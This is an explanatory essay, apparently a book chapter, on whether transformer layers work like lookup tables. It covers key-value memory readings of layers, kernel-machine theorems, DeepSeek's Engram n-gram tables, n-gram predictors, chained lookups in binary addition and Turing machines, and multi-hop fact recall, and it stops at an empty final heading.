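Neither neuron stores a row of the exclusive-or table. The first is active for three of the four inputs, and for (1, 1) it adds 2, although the right answer is 0. The second is active only for (1, 1), but its value of −2 isn't the answer for any input. The layer gets 0 only by adding the two contributions. Changing the first neuron's value from 1 to 2 would change three of the four answers.

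Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, use a different pair of neurons for the same function:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

The keys are now (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both values are 1. Of the four inputs, only (1, 0) activates the first neuron and only (0, 1) activates the second. Each value is the right answer for its input, and the output is 0 when neither key matches. This network is a small table with two rows and a default answer, so changing one value changes only one answer.

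The two networks give the same output for each of the four inputs, and we can use the same algebra to write both as key-value memories. To find out which one works like a table, we have to check which inputs each neuron responds to and what it adds to the output.

### Training examples as keys

Irie and colleagues also give a stronger result for a layer with one matrix, whose output is y = Wx. In this result, the keys are the training examples themselves.

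At training step t the layer receives an input x_t. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, produces a vector g_t, which contains the rate at which the error would rise with each number in the layer's output. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the jth input number and adds the result to the ith output number. Its gradient is therefore the ith entry of g_t times the jth entry of x_t. Gradient descent with step size η subtracts η times this from every weight. If we write e_t for −ηg_t, the error signal, then the weights after T steps are

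$$W=W_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,x_t^{\top}$$

where W₀ contains the starting weights. For a new input x, the output is

$$Wx=W_0x+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t\cdot x)\,e_t$$

The last sum is attention without softmax. The new input is the query, the training inputs are the keys, and the error signals are the values.

Suppose a layer with one output starts with weights of zero and trains on two inputs, (1, 0) with the error signal 0.5 and (1, 1) with the error signal −0.2. Its weights become (0.3, −0.2), so for the new input (2, 1) it outputs 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. We can get the same answer from the list of training examples. The dot products of the new input with the two training inputs are 2 and 3, and multiplying each by its error signal and adding the results gives 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4.

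This mathematics dates from the 1960s. Irie and colleagues added to it by recording such lists for small networks and examining them. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits, which produced 384,000 pairs for each layer. For 84.7% of the new images that the network classified correctly, the digit whose training examples got the most attention in the last layer was the correct one. They also tested a small recurrent language model on a sentence about a warship. The three training passages that got the most attention also came from pages about warships, and did not include a passage about the singer Nina Simone that had a similar structure.

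Part of every layer's output is a weighted sum over everything the network was trained on, but the values in that sum are corrections rather than answers. This weakens what may look like the best case yet for calling a network a lookup machine. Each correction depends on how wrong the network was when it saw the example, so an example it already handled perfectly would add nothing. The sum also has only one entry per training example, whereas Blockhead needs an entry for everything the judge could type.

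The trained network doesn't contain the list, either. Countless other pairs of inputs and error signals could have produced the weights (0.3, −0.2), and nobody could tell from the weights which ones did. The method of Irie and colleagues therefore works only if someone records the pairs during training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the list for a single layer could have 33 trillion pairs. In this form, the formula is also exact only for plain gradient descent, not for methods such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately.

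Irie and colleagues remark that nothing in the list is "forgotten", but the network can still lose the ability to do what it learned. They trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. All the digit examples were still in the sum, and leaving out the clothing examples would have restored the old accuracy, but the network has no way to do that. It classified one image of a 1 as a 3, apparently because of interference from pictures of dresses, which had the label 3.

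The same description also applies inside attention, because the projections that make queries, keys and values are layers with one matrix. According to Irie and colleagues, a head therefore retrieves twice, first from the training examples and then from the current text. The projections looked more like computation than any other part of attention, and they count as retrieval here only because the description treats every matrix trained by gradient descent that way.

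### Whether whole networks are kernel machines

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a similar claim about entire networks in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine computes

$$y(x)=b+\sum_n a_n\,K(x,x_n)$$

A kernel machine uses a similarity function K to compare a new input x with every training input x_n, then sums fixed coefficients a_n, each weighted by the corresponding similarity. Unlike the kernel smoother that matches attention, it doesn't divide by the sum of the similarities.

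Domingos's argument starts from a single small training step. The step changes the network's output for x by the dot product of two vectors, the change in the parameters and the gradient of that output. But the change in the parameters is itself a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes its own gradient, multiplied by a number that depends on its error. So each example moves the output for x in proportion to

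$$K_t(x,x_n)=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x_n)$$

Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same changes to the parameters would affect both outputs. Adding up all the steps gives the trained network's output as the untrained network's output plus a sum over the training examples.

Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it. In the slides for a talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he responded to the claim that deep networks discover new representations by writing, "They're just kernel machines with a particular kernel".

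One objection to Domingos's theorem is that its coefficients depend on the new input, which the definition of a kernel machine doesn't allow. If coefficients could vary freely with the input, practically any function would fit the formula. Courtois and colleagues call this dependence "difficult to interpret". Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, say that it leaves a collection of kernel machines with no single kernel to analyse. The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps, and Bell and colleagues found that steps of realistic size introduce a significant error.

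Later work has fixed much of this. Bell and colleagues derived an exact version for classifiers trained with the usual loss. It uses steps of realistic size and constant coefficients, but its kernel has to treat training inputs and new inputs differently. Guo, He and Morel extended the theorem to training on random batches and to Adam in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026). Their version describes the average output over the random choice of batches, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the step size.

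The formula holds up fairly well, but it doesn't follow that networks only memorise. In a traditional kernel machine, someone chooses K before training. Here, K depends on the network's parameters and changes as the network learns. Guo and colleagues note that the best networks clearly outperform machines whose kernels stay fixed at random initialisation, and in their experiments the kernel came to group inputs by class. If a network discovers a useful representation, K will reflect it, so what Domingos calls similarity includes that representation.

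Experiments by Courtois and colleagues make the formula look even less decisive. They trained networks to read a row of zeros and ones and report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd. One network, built from layers of their exclusive-or design with extra neurons to make learning easier, trained on 10,000 of the roughly 10¹⁴ possible 128-digit rows with ten ones. Its error on rows with twenty ones was 10⁻⁷, so it had learned the rule. A standard image network, trained on a two-dimensional version in which it had to fill in shapes from their outlines, was almost perfect on the kinds of shape it had trained on but failed on very different ones. If every network trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, then both of these are, so that description doesn't tell us which of them would learn the rule.

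### A description that fits everything

The algebra applies to transformers only because it applies to neural networks in general. It therefore can't show that transformers in particular are tables. (Millière and Buckner's "redescription fallacy" is a different error, which concerns what a system cannot do.)

Philosophers have had a similar argument about computers. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton without inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how this is supposed to work for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock changes slightly all the time, so it passes through seven different states, one for each minute. To show that it implements a machine that alternates between A and B, we label its first, third, fifth and seventh states A and the others B.

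In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a talk he first gave in 1990, Searle (2002) similarly argued that on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules would have the same structure as the program. He wanted to know what was special about the brain, and objected that saying "brains are digital computers because everything is a digital computer" doesn't answer that question.

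Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock matches only one run of the machine. To implement an automaton, an object must go from each state to the right next state however it got there, and this must hold even for states it never enters on that occasion. For example, we could label a rock's states to match the record of one minute at a turnstile, but nothing about the rock would determine what would have happened if someone had inserted a coin. Chalmers admits that any object with a clock and a dial could meet this condition for automata without inputs. He also requires separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*.

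The key-value description of a layer is more defensible than Putnam's description of the rock because it gives the right output for every possible input and correctly predicts what would happen if we changed a key or a value. But it is true of too many things. The encyclopedia discusses a closer parallel, the view that every physical system computes something but different systems compute different things. On that view, saying that a laptop computes explains little, and saying what it computes explains much more. Likewise, calling a layer a key-value memory tells us little until we describe its keys and values.

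Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude his wall, but that whether something counts as a computation would still depend on an observer. That worry has less force here, because the number of neurons active for a given text doesn't depend on whether anyone calls a neuron's input weights a "key".

### What would give the description content

At least four further claims would make the memory description informative, because each could be false of a given layer. All of them hold for the exclusive-or network with opposite keys.

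- **Few entries are active at once.** In a layer with random keys, symmetric around zero and without thresholds, about half the neurons would be active for any input. Some of the texts in Geva's tests activated almost that many.
- **Each key has one meaning.** An entry is easier to identify if its neuron responds to a single kind of input. The neurons in Geva's sample responded to several patterns on average.
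- **Each value makes sense alone.** The value −2 in the network with identical keys doesn't, because its effect depends on what the other neuron adds. Geva and colleagues picked out the 100 values with the most confident predictions. For 46 of them, the predicted token came next in at least one of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most. That is far better than for typical neurons, but it is a low bar for a selected group.
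- **Someone can edit one entry alone.** Changing a value in the network with opposite keys alters one answer out of four. Edits to facts in language models often alter other facts as well.

A layer can satisfy these conditions to different degrees, and different neurons in the same layer can differ too.

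## Language models with real lookup tables built in

Some recent models contain real lookup tables alongside their ordinary layers, so we can compare the two directly. The best-known design is Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues from DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They note that much of any text consists of names and set phrases that hardly ever change. They argue that a standard transformer can't look these up, so it has to "simulate retrieval through computation".

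### From the last few tokens to a row

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. At each position in the text, Engram looks up the 2-gram and the 3-gram that end there:

1. A fixed list gives the same number to tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, so "Apple" and " apple" count as one. This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. A hash function, which is a fixed piece of arithmetic, turns the numbers in each n-gram into a row number.
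3. The program fetches that row, a vector learned in training, without comparing it with any other row. It does this with eight hash functions for each length of n-gram, each with its own table, and joins the 16 rows into one long vector.
4. The network makes a key k and a value v from this vector. It compares the key with h, the current vector in the residual stream, to get a number between 0 and 1 called the gate.
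5. The layer multiplies the value by the gate, mixes in a little from neighbouring positions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

With h and k rescaled to a standard length and d numbers in each, the gate is

$$\alpha=\sigma\left(\frac{h\cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The function σ turns a score of 3 into about 0.95 and a score of −3 into about 0.05, so the gate can give the only entry a weight near 0. Attention's softmax could not do this, because it always gives a single entry a weight of 1.

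Engram uses several hash functions because any one of them can send different n-grams to the same row. Suppose a toy hash function multiplies the first token's number by 3 and the second's by 5, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by 11. The pair (12, 7) gives a sum of 71 and (4, 3) gives 27, so both go to row 5. A second function, with multipliers 2 and 7 and a table of 13 rows, sends the same pairs to rows 8 and 3. Two n-grams that collide in one table will probably have separate rows in most of the others.

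*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies this design to a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. The model has 40 blocks, each an attention layer with its feed-forward layer, and the tables feed into blocks 2 and 15. The tables also cover 4-grams, so each of these two blocks fetches 24 rows per token. Each row holds 256 numbers, so the model reads 12,288 of the 196 billion stored numbers for each token.

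Each table has about 16 million rows, but the reduced vocabulary allows nearly 10 billion token pairs, or about 600 per row. Most of these pairs never occur in real text.

Because the addresses depend only on the tokens, a program can start fetching rows before the network reaches the layer that needs them. This lets the tables stay in the computer's ordinary memory instead of taking up space on its graphics processors. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) reports that this left room for a 36% larger KV cache, while the model generated text at a similar speed.

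### Dividing a model between table and computation

Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested how best to divide the parameters left idle for each token between experts and a lookup table, using models divided into experts, like V4-Pro. They trained models with about 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters. At each size, they kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token the same for every split.

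The best models had 20 to 25% of the idle parameters in the table. At the larger model size, the prediction error fell from 1.7248 without a table to 1.7109, so the probability of the right token typically rose by about 1.4%. Models with about 60% in the table did no better than those without one.

The researchers then trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 specialised experts in each layer, while the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion parameters in place of the other 17.

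| Benchmark | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about little-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

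Reasoning improved at least as much as factual recall, which is surprising for a table of short phrases. But some of the differences are small. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there is five more correct programs.

Other groups have found smaller gains or none. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added its own version of Engram to a transformer with a billion parameters, and the average score rose only from 55.61 to 55.81. In *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Engram raised the average from 51.95 to 52.43 in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 45.62 to 45.03 in one with 0.92 billion.

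The clearest failure is in *Think Twice* (2026), a report on two models called Metis-1.6. By the end of training, their average gates were no higher than 0.0141, so the models used almost nothing from the tables, and the developers removed them before release. The developers point out that the first two layers already combined neighbouring tokens before the first lookup, and that unrelated n-grams shared rows. A table may help only if the rest of the network doesn't already do the same work.

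### What the early layers no longer have to do

An ordinary transformer needs several layers to work out who "Diana, Princess of Wales" is. Cheng, Tian and colleagues reproduce an earlier experiment that translated the vector at "Wales" into words after different layers. The translation described a country in the United Kingdom after the first two layers, a royal title by the fourth, and Diana herself only at the sixth. A stored row for "Princess of Wales" could supply part of this information at once.

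Two measurements suggest that Engram does save the early layers some work. When the researchers turned the vectors after each layer into next-token predictions, predictions from the early layers were closer to the final ones in the model with a table than in the model without one. They also compared the two models' vectors at the ends of names, and found that layer 5 of the model with a table was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without one.

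Cheng, Tian and colleagues conclude that the table has the same effect as making the network deeper. That goes somewhat further than their measurements show, since similar vectors don't prove that the layers before them did the same work. But tests of the table's position support their explanation. In a smaller model, a single table helped most in block 2 and less in later blocks, as we would expect if the model had already worked out the phrases by then. It also helped less in block 1 than in block 2, probably because the gate needs some information from attention about the rest of the text.

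The table may also leave attention free for other tasks. Two models, one with a table and one without, had the same prediction error before extra training on long texts. After that training, the model with the table found several requested items in a long text 97.0% of the time, against 84.2% for the other.

They also set the table's output to zero in a trained model. The model kept only 29 to 44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answers are in the prompt. The large drop on factual benchmarks is consistent with the gain of just 0.2 points on PopQA, because removing a table shows where a model stores its facts, while comparing models trained with and without one shows whether the table let the model learn more of them. The model without a table had learned nearly as many of PopQA's facts and must have stored them in its other parameters.

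Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, found a similar division in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When they removed its tables, the model's PopQA score fell from 44.2 to 20.9, while its score on GSM8K's school maths problems fell only from 96.4 to 95.8. But the division isn't universal. When they removed the tables from LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with n-gram tables, its GSM8K score fell from 90.8 to 13.0.

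### When the gate shuts out a row

The program fetches rows for every phrase, including useless ones, so what the table contributes depends on the gate. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash while it answered questions such as "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?"

The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens, the 2-gram rows at "The" came up about half a million times, and those at "Pianoplayers" at most 15 times. More generally, common phrases tended to have small gates and rare names large ones. Geva and colleagues had suggested that single neurons in feed-forward layers cache very frequent patterns, but the real table here seems to matter most for rare ones.

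The researchers were studying quantisation, which saves space by storing each number less precisely. The model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author with the original tables, but named Ellen Gilchrist when the tables stored about one bit per number. The gates hardly changed, so the error came from the values. Han and colleagues found that two bits per number were enough to keep the PopQA score at 43.7, so the rows still work after a good deal of rounding.

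The gate also depends on context, so the tokens select the row, but the rest of the text affects how much of it gets through. One row that the model fetches for "a good" had an average gate of about 0.11 in "key to a good holiday" but only about 0.014 in "there is a good and clear reason". (These are root-mean-square averages over the model's four parallel residual streams.)

A single gate scales the whole row, however, so it can't keep one part and suppress another. Yang and colleagues give the example of "the bank", whose row may have to represent both a financial institution and the side of a river. Later layers have to separate the two meanings.

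### Comparing the table with a feed-forward layer

Learned memory layers fall between Engram and an ordinary feed-forward layer. They have a very large number of keys and values but use only the best matches. The best-known is Product-Key Memory (2019), which *Memory Grafting* describes as a replacement for the feed-forward layer. It splits the query in two and compares each half with its own list of half-keys. With 1,000 half-keys in each list, there are a million combinations, each with its own value. A combination's score is the sum of its two halves' scores, so the layer can find the best combinations after only 2,000 comparisons.

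| | Engram table | Product-Key Memory | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the address | The last few tokens | A computed vector | A computed vector |
| Entries used per token | 24 in each Engram block of V4.1-Flash | A few best matches | About 400 to 2,000 of 4,096 in Geva's tests |
| Comparisons needed if the number of entries doubles | Still none | About 1.4 times as many | Twice as many |

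The most important difference is in how entries are addressed. "Anthony Burgess" and "the man who wrote *A Clockwork Orange*" share no tokens, so they lead to unrelated rows in an Engram table. A feed-forward layer can still respond to both phrases in the same way if earlier layers have encoded that they refer to the same person.

Engram's tables share most features with Blockhead's. The rows exist before the conversation starts, and the addressing is exact once the tokens have been normalised. Changing a row affects only the n-grams that lead to it. Several n-grams can share a row, which *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) compares to averaging them. To change a fact, *EngramEdit* (2026) leaves the original tables alone and stores each change separately under its exact n-gram, so an edit to one phrase can't spread to another through a shared row.

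But an Engram row is a vector for later layers to use, not a reply. It also covers at most four tokens, whereas Blockhead's entries cover the whole conversation. N-grams can share rows, so the table doesn't have to grow with the number of phrases it covers.

### Predicting a transformer from a table of counts

We can also test how well a table predicts the output of a transformer that doesn't contain one. The simplest method is to count which tokens follow each n-gram in the training text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) uses this method on a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories.

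One fixed rule finds the longest sequence of up to seven tokens at the end of the current text that also occurs in the training text, then predicts the token that most often followed it there. On new stories, this matched the transformer's top prediction 56.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% when the rule used only the last token.

Nguyen then allowed 378 rules, which could also ignore some tokens or let any token stand in their place. After "the tired dog", for example, a rule might count what follows "the", then any word, then "dog". For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The rule's top prediction now matched the transformer's 78% of the time, or 79% with another measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

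These higher figures don't show that a table could replace the transformer. Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer, and the table includes no method for choosing the next rule. He calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. Even the 56.7% is hard to interpret, because many words in a children's story are easy to guess, and any two good predictors will often agree on them.

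During training, the transformer's predictions first became more like those of the short rules. Later they became less like those of rules that used four tokens or fewer, but continued to get closer to those of rules that used six or seven. So the transformer seems to start with simple word statistics and then take more of the text into account.

*Infini-gram* (2024) removes the limit on length and searches a trillion tokens for the longest match. It reports that combining this kind of table with existing neural language models can improve their predictions, so the table must contain useful information that those models had not learned or did not use.

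Some evidence suggests that an ordinary model also contains phrase-like information. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) averaged the embeddings of neighbouring tokens in Qwen3-8B and compared the results with the model's internal vectors. At one layer, the average similarity was 0.312, against 0.172 when they shuffled the positions. But similarity to an average of nearby tokens doesn't show that the model stores each phrase as an entry.

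### What a table can take over

Cheng, Tian and colleagues improved their model by replacing some of its experts with a table. We wouldn't expect this to help much if the experts already worked as an efficient table of phrases. But the improvement also suggests that ordinary layers use some of their computation on tasks that a table could do, just as a pocket calculator works out 7 × 8 when the answer could be looked up.

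The table was useful only up to a point, since the best models kept at least three quarters of their idle parameters in experts. This limit applies to tables addressed by two or three tokens. We can't infer from this limit how much more a memory addressed by computed vectors could take over, and such a memory would still need other layers to compute its addresses.

These experiments also don't show how a model without tables stores its facts. It answered almost as many of the PopQA questions as the model with a table, but it could have stored the facts in something close to separate entries or in parameters that many facts share.

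## What layers of lookups compute when they are stacked

Whether a layer fetches a row from a real table or uses neurons to do something similar, later layers can use its output as the address for another lookup. Chaining lookups can save an enormous amount of storage, but only if many inputs share the same tables. The tree version of Blockhead also chains lookups, since each remark leads to another list of possible remarks, but it doesn't save storage this way because each list is used for only one opening of a conversation.

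### Adding with eight rows

Binary addition shows how much sharing can save. We work from right to left, and in each column we need only the two digits and the carry from the column before:

| First digit | Second digit | Carry in | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
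| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In binary, 11 + 6 is 1011 + 0110. The rightmost column has 1 and 0 with no carry, so the table gives 1 and a carry of 0. The next column has 1 and 1, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The remaining two columns each have a 0, a 1 and a carry of 1, so each also gives 0 and a carry of 1. The last carry becomes the leftmost digit, and the answer is 10001, or 17.

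A table listing the sum of every two 20-digit binary numbers would need 2^40 rows, about 1.1 trillion, and a table for 21-digit numbers would need four times as many. The small table, which adds two digits and a carry, has eight rows in both cases, and we use it once more for the 21st digit.

This works because the carry reduces everything to the right of a column to one digit, much as the turnstile reduces its history to "locked" or "unlocked". Using the same small table for every column also spreads errors. If its last row gave a sum digit of 0 instead of 1, about 84% of all 20-digit sums would come out wrong, whereas a misprint in the full table affects only one sum.

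### From addition to any computation

Engineers build processors out of small lookup tables. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made largely of lookup cells with configurable wiring between them. A typical cell has six inputs and stores 64 bits, one for each combination of inputs. Two cells can hold the adder's table, one for the sum digit and one for the carry, and twenty such pairs can add 20-digit numbers. With enough cells, and circuits that hold a bit until the next clock tick, an engineer can configure the chip as a processor that runs ordinary programs.

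Turing's model of a computer, from 1936, needs only one table. The machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a current state. For each state and symbol, a rule table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, uses a machine that checks whether brackets balance. With more descriptive names for the states, and x for a crossed-out bracket, its rules are:

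| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left end | left end | right | Scan |
| Scan | ( | ( | right | Scan |
| Scan | ) | x | left | Match |
| Scan | x | x | right | Scan |
| Scan | right end | right end | left | Check |
| Match | x | x | left | Match |
| Match | ( | x | right | Scan |
| Match | left end | x | left | Not balanced |
| Check | x | x | left | Check |
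| Check | ( | x | left | Not balanced |
| Check | left end | left end | right | Balanced |

The machine scans right until it finds a closing bracket, crosses it out, then goes back and crosses out the nearest opening one. When it reaches the right end, it checks that no opening brackets remain. These eleven rows work for strings of any length, while a list of answers for every string of 20 brackets would need about a million rows.

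Turing also proved that a single fixed rule table can imitate every other Turing machine if the tape starts with a description of the machine to imitate. So a small table can compute anything a computer can, given a memory and enough repetitions. The rule table has all four marks of a table when its inputs are pairs of states and symbols, but the whole machine doesn't have all four when its inputs are strings, because one row affects the answers to countless strings and the table doesn't grow with the number of strings.

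### A transformer that runs the rule table

Bates's library turns any such rule table into the weights of a transformer, without training. Each pass through the layers that write the output carries out one step of the machine:

1. A feed-forward layer looks up the rule. It has one neuron for each pair of state and symbol, which computes ReLU(state + symbol − 1). The current state and symbol have the value 1 and all others 0, so exactly one neuron is active. Its value contains the new state, the symbol to write and the direction.
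2. More feed-forward layers, which do the work of the eight-row table, add 1 to the head's position or subtract 1 from it.
3. Attention finds the symbol at the new position. The transformer has no tape, only vectors from earlier steps, so attention looks for the last step that wrote to that position. If there is none, the transformer uses the symbol from the original input.

Bates multiplies the attention scores by 9,999, which in practice makes attention an exact lookup. With a limit of 100 steps, the bracket machine needs only 59 numbers per vector. Doubling the step limit adds one adder and one attention layer. Bates also cites a proof that a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate any Turing machine if it can read a long enough text.

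### What training makes of such parts

Bates chose every weight, so his library doesn't show whether training would find a similar solution. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, studied a design that learns its solution through training. Its attention heads select positions and copy or add up what is there, and its feed-forward layers act as lookup tables. Training starts with soft mixtures of choices and gradually makes the choices exact, until a program can print the result as Python code.

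Lee and colleagues first wrote some solutions by hand to see how many layers they needed. Adding two numbers of n digits took n + 2 layers, or 22 layers for 20 digits. A transformer can't normally send its vectors through the same layer twice in one pass, so each step of the carry needed its own layer. But they don't claim that this is the smallest solution. Each column produces a carry, blocks one or passes one on, so repeatedly combining neighbouring columns in pairs, as in the shortcuts of Liu and colleagues, would work out the carries for 20 columns in five rounds.

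Another task was to list the values in a sequence from most to least frequent. The solution has only two layers, but its lookup table grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of possible values. With six values, the table has about 260,000 entries for a length of 8 and 17 million for a length of 16. A network can therefore make up for missing depth with a bigger table.

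Training often failed to find solutions that the design could express. On sums of one- and two-digit numbers, the best of the first 240 models got the whole answer right only 2.73% of the time. Better training examples and other changes raised this to 76.30%, but the improved program still gave 31 for 19 + 22, apparently dropping the carry. Making a model's soft choices exact also lowered accuracy. One soft model scored 90.50%, but the program extracted from it scored 14.16%. Counting how often each value occurred was much easier. After retraining with added examples of larger counts, all five models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs.

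### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Ordinary language models, whose parts are much less tidy, can also use the result of one step in the next. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that the state is Texas, or it could have memorised that these words go together. To find out, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, and the researchers traced which features activated which others.

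The features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that make the names of capitals more likely outputs, and these combined with the Texas features to make "Austin" more likely. The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing the Dallas features. The Texas features became weaker, and the model named other state capitals.

In the most telling test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas". If the model had stored only a complete answer to the question about Dallas, there would have been no state to swap. The second step seems to work with whichever state it receives.

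Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised association operated alongside the two steps. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample. The substitute only approximates the original model and copies its attention patterns without explaining them.

### How often two steps succeed

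Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested models on questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", with written reasoning turned off. They used a question only if the model knew each fact separately. In another version, they put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains of facts. These are results for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families:

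| Facts to combine | Facts in the prompt | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | at most 12% |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

Smaller models can fail at two-step lookups even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three people's birth years and three statements of the form "A was born in the same year as B". Models with eight billion parameters were almost perfect when the prompt stated the requested year directly. When they had to find the year through another person, the best model was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

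Where a transformer stores facts may make them harder to combine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts appeared in two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions during training. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it had learned both facts.

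By the fifth layer, the model had usually found the intermediate answer, the equivalent of Texas in the earlier example. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact. But when the model learned that fact in isolation, the lower layers supplied the answer and the upper layers only passed it on. The fact was therefore stored in layers that the computation had already passed through.

Binary addition doesn't have this problem, because every column uses the same table. Zhang and colleagues similarly made the upper four layers of their transformer use the same weights as the lower four. It then learned to answer all the types of two-step question.

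*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o couldn't combine two newly taught facts, but could sometimes combine a new fact with one from their original training.

The newest models do better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer some four- or five-step questions without written reasoning, though it misses others. It reportedly reuses some of its layers, but Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as adding layers does. We therefore can't tell how much of Astra's improvement comes from the reuse itself.

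### Matching fragments of old solutions

In 2023, there was more reason to doubt that transformers could chain steps at all. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. After extra training on multiplication, GPT-3 did very well on problems of the sizes used in that training but failed on larger ones.

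The researchers drew each solution as a graph of steps. When a model answered correctly, larger pieces of that graph tended to appear in its training data. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of solutions they had seen, without necessarily learning the general procedure. They also argued that errors build up over many steps. If each step is 99% reliable and one mistake spoils the answer, a 100-step calculation succeeds only 37% of the time.

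Later models score much higher. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without writing out any steps. The model's interface doesn't let testers begin its answer for it, so selection may have affected this figure. A high score also doesn't rule out fragment matching, since a newer model may have seen more fragments.

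Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, showed that one small transformer was not just recalling memorized answers. They trained it on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", using arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 58. They left about 30% of all number pairs out of the training data in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, "c = 1, c + 3" was too. The model still got 99.4% of these missing cases right.

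The model's attention looked up the number assigned to a letter, and the feed-forward layer added it using the same calculation it used for numbers given directly. This worked only when training included at least about a quarter of all possible pairs. Large language models may add in other ways, which the next section describes.

So fragment matching doesn't explain everything transformers do. But their success still depends on what training covers, as the failures in Zhang's experiment show.

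### The limits of a fixed depth

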